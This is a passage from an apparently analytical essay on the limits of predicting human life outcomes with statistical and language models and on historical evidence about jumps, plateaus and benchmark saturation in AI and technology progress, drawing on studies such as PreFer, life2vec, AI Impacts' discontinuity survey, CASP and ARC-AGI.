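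The interviews can't show how much each cause contributed. A family can usually find an explanation for a child's grades afterwards, and many children lose a parent without failing at school. But Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, which suggests that the missing facts differ from child to child.

### Whole populations and language models

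Danish researchers used far more data to challenge the idea of a practical limit. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) drew on daily records of health, work, income and address for Denmark's six million inhabitants from 2008 to 2015. The researchers wrote each life as a sequence of events in an artificial language and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to find patterns in these sequences. The program, life2vec, predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the next four years.

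The program scored 0.41 for predicting early death, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That was 11% better than other methods, including life tables, logistic regression and other neural networks. Savcisens and colleagues concluded that accurate individual predictions are possible. The result shows that scores aren't as low for every outcome as they are for grades and evictions. But at 0.41 the program still makes many errors, and early death may be easier to predict than grades because serious illness often comes first. The program did better for people with more health events on record.

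Even for death, the accuracy of predictions depends greatly on the facts available and the time span. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* tried to predict age at death from basic social and demographic facts, and its best model had an R² of only 0.013. Most of the model's predictions fell between 76 and 82, whether people had died young or old.

A Dutch contest called PreFer compared methods more directly. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One part of the contest used a survey, with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and the other used government registers covering about six million.

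The score was F1, which combines recall, the share of new parents that a program finds, with precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best program on the registers found 64% of the new parents, and 55% of its positive predictions were right, for an F1 of 0.59. The best program on the survey found 66%, and 91% of its positive predictions were right, for an F1 of 0.76. Both were collections of decision trees, an established method. A transformer like life2vec and a language model each had an F1 of 0.57 on the registers. The language model took each person's records as plain text, a method that *The Book of Life approach* (2025) describes.

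Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) had more success with a language model in *LifeSentence*. They trained the model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey and used it to predict the next event in a person's life, such as a marriage, a new job or a diagnosis. The table compares the gains.

| Study and prediction | Measure | Baseline | Best new result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantrell and colleagues, typical outcome at 15 | R² | One fact | 0.01 higher |
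| Savcisens and colleagues, death within four years | Correlation score | About 0.37, best rival | 0.41 |
| Sivak and colleagues, births from registers | F1 | 0.19, basic demographic facts | 0.59 |
| Sivak and colleagues, births from survey | F1 | 0.25, basic demographic facts | 0.76 |
| The same | F1 | 0.64, stated intentions | 0.76 |
| Liu and colleagues, type of next event | Share right | 52.9%, logistic regression | 61.6% |
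| Liu and colleagues, type of event and age | Share right | 8.6%, logistic regression | 35.3% |

The threefold gains over demographic facts in PreFer are misleading. Only 15% of people in the registers had a child, and the demographic formula predicted a child only when it put the chance at 50% or more, which must have been rare. Several teams instead chose the threshold that gave the highest F1. Predicting a child for everyone would give an F1 of 0.26 on the registers and 0.36 on the survey, both better than the formula. In overall accuracy, the winning register program was only slightly better than always predicting no child, at 87% compared with 85%.

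A formula based only on whether and when people planned to have a child beat 62% of the survey entries. It achieved most of the performance of the best program, which used thousands of survey answers.

The German gains are more convincing, particularly for timing. XGBoost, a strong conventional method, got both the type of event and the age right in 15.0% of cases, less than half the language model's share. XGBoost got the type alone right in 58.2% of cases, and the language model made only about 8% fewer errors. Some of the events are also routine. The start of military service is almost always followed by its end, a pattern the older methods failed to learn. The task also guarantees that another event will happen, whereas a city trying to prevent evictions doesn't know whether one is coming.

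Language models are not always the most accurate predictors. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), ordinary regression predicted people's life satisfaction from their other survey answers more accurately than four language models did, though those models are now old. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) found that language models contained considerable information about some economic variables and much less about others.

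### How much of the error is chance?

PreFer is unusual because its organisers could estimate part of the error floor. They simulated a population in which age, partnership and intentions determined who tried for a child, while the month of conception, miscarriage and failed contraception were left to chance. A formula given all three facts about everyone reached an F1 of 0.86 to 0.94 for the survey population, depending on how many births came from failed contraception. The best real program scored 0.76.

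That leaves a gap which chance in reproduction doesn't explain. The simulation assumes that couples never separate or change their minds, so the true ceiling is probably lower. But health or genetic data might predict some of what the simulation treats as luck.

Training on more people would not close much of the gap. With the register data, gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 training examples, though four million were available. As in the Fragile Families Challenge, the programs also failed on the same people: the five best register programs all missed the same 21% of new parents. Adding the register program's predictions to the survey program raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom both were available, so adding different facts helped more than changing the method.

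### Does social prediction differ in kind?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that predicting social outcomes differs in kind from perception, such as recognising a face. The argument for their view is that a photograph usually contains the answer, so a better method can keep finding more of it, while a survey can't record later events, such as a death in the family the following year. Narayanan was one of the researchers on the Fragile Families paper, and Sivak and Stulp, two of PreFer's organisers, list both him and Kapoor on the team that entered the language model.

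Given the same facts, very different programs have usually predicted reoffending and life outcomes with similar accuracy, close to that of a simple formula. Deep networks did not bring a drop in errors like the one on the ImageNet image-recognition test in 2012.

Predicting social outcomes may not differ in kind from perception, because perception has error floors too. Programs can't tell identical twins apart or find tumours that don't show up in a scan, just as they can't distinguish two children with identical records, because the input doesn't contain the information they need. Social outcomes also vary widely in how predictable they are, with R² ranging from about zero to 0.63 in a single study and no clear break between the predictable and the unpredictable. New kinds of information can also lower the floor. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than*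 reports that language models could predict cognitive ability and education from essays by Britons born in 1958 about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment.

The evidence therefore suggests that the limit on accuracy depends on which facts the program has, rather than being fixed for social prediction as a whole. But some of the facts that matter don't exist yet when the program makes its prediction, whereas in image recognition they usually do. Sivak and colleagues point out that researchers can repeat the Dutch contest on each new group of residents. This would produce a yearly record of errors in predicting births, like the records that already exist for face and speech recognition.

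## What records of many tasks show about jumps and plateaus

The tasks covered so far are not a random sample, because researchers keep long records mostly for problems that many people work on, and writers tend to cite records with dramatic changes. Studies that pool dozens or thousands of records reduce this problem, but none removes it. They also offer evidence on an old dispute about how quickly machines pass through the range of human skill.

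### How wide is the human range?

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for a quick passage through the human range in his essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He argued that all humans sit close together on a scale that runs from mice to minds far beyond ours. The "village idiot" and Einstein seem far apart because we normally deal only with other people, but they have the same brain parts, and their brains differ far less from each other than from a chimpanzee's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used a similar chart, which the forum post *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* names after both men. The blog Slate Star Codex paraphrases Yudkowsky as warning against timelines that put machines at mouse level in 2020 and chimp level in 2030, as if the steps were equal.

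Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the researcher Paul Christiano and others expect mostly continuous progress. Christiano thinks incredibly powerful AI will come years after AI that is merely very powerful.

The two views can both be true, because a steady trend crosses a narrow range quickly. If the range of human ability at a task is narrow, a program that took decades to match a poor human performer should beat the best one soon afterwards. If progress is continuous, each record should be only a little better than the last, and weaker versions should exist for years before a superhuman one. Yudkowsky was writing about general intelligence, so single tasks test his claim only indirectly.

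AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* disputes the claim that similar brains must have similar ability. Runners have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would differ in ability even if improving on the best brain were extremely hard. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't make a better machine easy to design. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* also rejects the narrow-range argument outright.

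The time programs took to cross the human range is more direct evidence. They took about fifty years in chess and more than thirty in Go. The table adds two tasks from AI Impacts and two from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*.

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Respectable amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | 42 |
| Limit hold'em poker | Better than average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
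| Summarising text | Beginner, 2005 | Average person, 2019 | 14 |
| The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Weaker champions | Beat a leading champion, 2011 | 2–3 |

The poker figure is too long for a fair comparison, because a program can beat every human well before it is unbeatable. If the endpoint is instead Polaris, a 2007 program that beat a team of six professionals, the figure falls to about ten years. The summarising figure mixes two tasks, since the 2005 program picked out existing sentences and the 2019 program wrote new ones. The *Jeopardy!* figure covers only the top of the human range, and AI Impacts guesses that the whole range would have taken at least a decade.

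Games are therefore evidence against a quick passage through the range of human skill, but image classification supports it. After decades of research on recognising objects, programs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in about three years. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its examples are board games and that other tasks may behave differently.

In 2025 Yudkowsky accepted that he had underestimated how long general models would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He added that the progress so far had taken about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history.

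### Jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, looked for jumps in technology of all kinds. Its researchers measured a jump by how many years early a new record arrived:

jump = (new record − old record) / past gain per year − years since the old record

Suppose a record rose by 2 a year until it reached 600, stood there for five years, and then a new machine reached 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. If the past trend was exponential, the same calculation uses logarithms.

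The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship sizes to explosives. They called a jump robust if the new record was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends with such a jump | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 12 (32%) |
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

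The percentages are too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain a jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate count in which 12 of 50 technologies showed a big jump. If closer study confirmed a third of those, 4 of the 50, or 8%, would have a large and robust jump, and the post suggests that even this may be too high. In the AI Impacts sample, large robust jumps accounted for an average of only 14% of a trend's total progress.

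*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, which include the first Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Nuclear weapons drew on newly discovered physics and a huge investment. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, seems to have been built mainly because one famous engineer thought it was a good idea.

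Some jumps occurred because the measure counted only results past a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could set a transatlantic speed record until one could fly the whole way. When one did in 1919, the record speed jumped about fourfold. Grace argues that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted a similar jump in 1957, when missiles first achieved intercontinental range. AI tests that give credit only for complete success can produce the same effect.

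The size of a jump also depends on which trend it is compared with and what is measured. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve that fitted the data better. The first Atlantic cable was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend for sending a 140-character message, but a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

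Only two of the 38 trends, chess and image recognition up to AlexNet, concern AI, and neither jumped by ten years. AlphaGo, which was 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend in Go, would have qualified, but Go was not on the list.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them rare in fast-moving fields. If errors halve every 16 months, as they did on ImageNet from 2012 to 2015, ten years of progress is 7.5 halvings. To jump that far, a program would have to cut errors about 180-fold in one step, from 16% to 0.09%, which is below the smallest estimate of ImageNet's labelling error rate. The lack of ten-year jumps is therefore weak evidence that progress in AI is smooth.

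A lasting change in the rate of progress may matter more than the jump itself. Before the new ceramic of 1987, the highest temperature at which any material conducted electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year. Afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. ImageNet errors also fell faster in the years after AlexNet than before it.

### Six kinds of algorithm

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) had already studied software on its own in six fields: logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. Progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year. Better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware.

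In contests for solving logic problems, programs improved by 5–15% a year, which doubles performance in 5 to 14 years. Some programs for planning problems doubled in speed every year. But planning drew attention partly because it had improved so much, so Grace trusted contests more than surveys of problems chosen afterwards. Although average progress was smooth, programs improved greatly on some logic problems and hardly at all on others.

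Grace found steeply diminishing gains in machine learning accuracy, but she measured them in percentage points, a scale on which even a steady halving of errors seems to slow down.

Grace's report came out in December 2013, just over a year after AlexNet, and AI Impacts later cautioned that machine learning had sped up since. Go is a clearer example of steady progress giving no sign of a coming jump. Grace found that Go programs had gained about one stone of handicap a year for three decades, but AlphaGo broke that trend less than two years after her report.

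### Thousands of benchmarks

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) compiled results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a public repository. Only about half the benchmarks had results from three or more dates, so many had no curve to study.

The researchers had a program sort 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. Each curve had at least five entries spread over at least a year.

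| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little improvement | 378 | 35% |
| Little improvement, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Ott and colleagues concluded that progress on a given task is rather unpredictable. A flat curve could mean that methods had stalled, that the benchmark was saturated, or that researchers had lost interest.

Some of the variety may come from how the curves were compared. Each curve was rescaled so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest became 1. A rise from 97.0% to 97.5% accuracy can therefore look just like a rise from 20% to 90%, so a "burst" may be a tiny gain.

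The method could also mistake steady progress for a plateau. If a program's error rate halves every year, falling from 40% to 1.25% over five years, its stretched accuracy curve makes 90% of its rise in the first three years and looks nearly flat after that.

The repository is also incomplete. To estimate how much it missed, the researchers read 365 of the 7,595 papers connected with 20 of the data sets. Fourteen reported a record that the repository should have contained, which implies about 291 record-setting papers in all. The repository had 95, or about a third. Because this estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to three fifths. If the missing papers fall in the middle of a curve, gradual progress will look like a plateau followed by a sudden jump.

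### When top scores converge

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks for language models and judged 29 of them to be highly saturated. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s1 − s5, with SE, the difference that chance alone might produce:

R = (s1 − s5) / SE

saturation = exp(−R²)

The result is close to 1 when the top five models are practically tied and close to 0 when their scores clearly differ. Akhtar and colleagues counted a benchmark as highly saturated at 0.7 or above.

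Akhtar and colleagues also counted each test as having only the square root of its actual number of questions, so that a few huge tests would not dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. Saturation is 0.82, which is high, if the test counts as having 100 questions, but practically zero if it counts as having all 10,000. When they used the full sizes, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five categories. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the figure of 29 in 60.

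A high value can also occur when models have not mastered the task, for example when five models all score about 30% and are practically tied. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and note that a new method can end it.

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The trend with age was not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation in an analysis of all the factors together. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because they can detect smaller differences. Expert-written benchmarks also seemed to last longer. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

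### A jump in predicting protein structures

Protein structure prediction is one of the clearest cases of a plateau that ended in a jump. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, teams predict three-dimensional protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The score, from 0 to 100, reflects how much of the protein a program puts in roughly the right place.

In DeepMind's summary of the results, the best team's median score on the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to copy, stayed around 30 to 40 from 2006 to 2016, with no clear trend. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020.

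AI Impacts' formula doesn't work here because it divides by the past yearly gain, which was about zero. Suppose instead that scores had been rising by one point a year, a generous assumption, and stood at 40 in 2016. The trend would then have reached 42 in 2018 and 44 in 2020. A score of 58 in 2018 would be a jump of 16 years, and the rise to 87 in 2020 would add another 27. AlphaFold 2 would then be 43 years ahead of the trend, compared with about a decade for AlphaGo.

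The 2020 improvement was much larger than the 2018 one on a logarithmic scale. The distance from a perfect score fell from about 60 points to 42 in 2018 (0.5 halvings), and then to 13 in 2020 (1.7 halvings). The proteins change with each contest, so small differences between years mean little, but both improvements are far too large to come from an easier set.

The jump did not extend to every related problem. In the 2024 contest, the most recent with published results, programs predicted most single proteins well but still did poorly on RNA molecules unlike any known structure, on how antibodies attach to their targets, and on how tightly a drug binds to a protein. Laboratories have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, so a shortage of examples is probably part of the reason for the poor results on RNA.

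### Benchmarks that last months

Tests for general models now become obsolete quickly. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Eighteen months later, it said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59% of them, or about 82 tasks, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those tasks make up about 16% of the whole set, so a program that solved everything correctly might score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores. Akhtar and colleagues cite the benchmark as an example of a plateau caused by the test rather than by the limits of the models.

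ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles from 2019, lasted longer. Akhtar and colleagues listed it among the few benchmarks that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. But by July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had verified scores of 97.5% and 98% on the original version.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive games, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. AI therefore came close to a perfect score in less than six months only if the second result counts.

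Even a perfect score on such a test can't rule out rare failures. If a program solves 500 tasks without a mistake, we can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below 0.6%, by the same formula as for driverless cars. Errors also accumulate over long jobs. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 67% of the time.

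A test can also leave out the kind of error that matters most to users. In December 2019 Google's summarising program PEGASUS matched human summaries on several types of document. But *AI Performance on Human Tasks* cites a study from the same year in which 8–30% of the summaries written by various programs contradicted or misstated the original text. People who read a summary instead of the original are unlikely to notice these errors.
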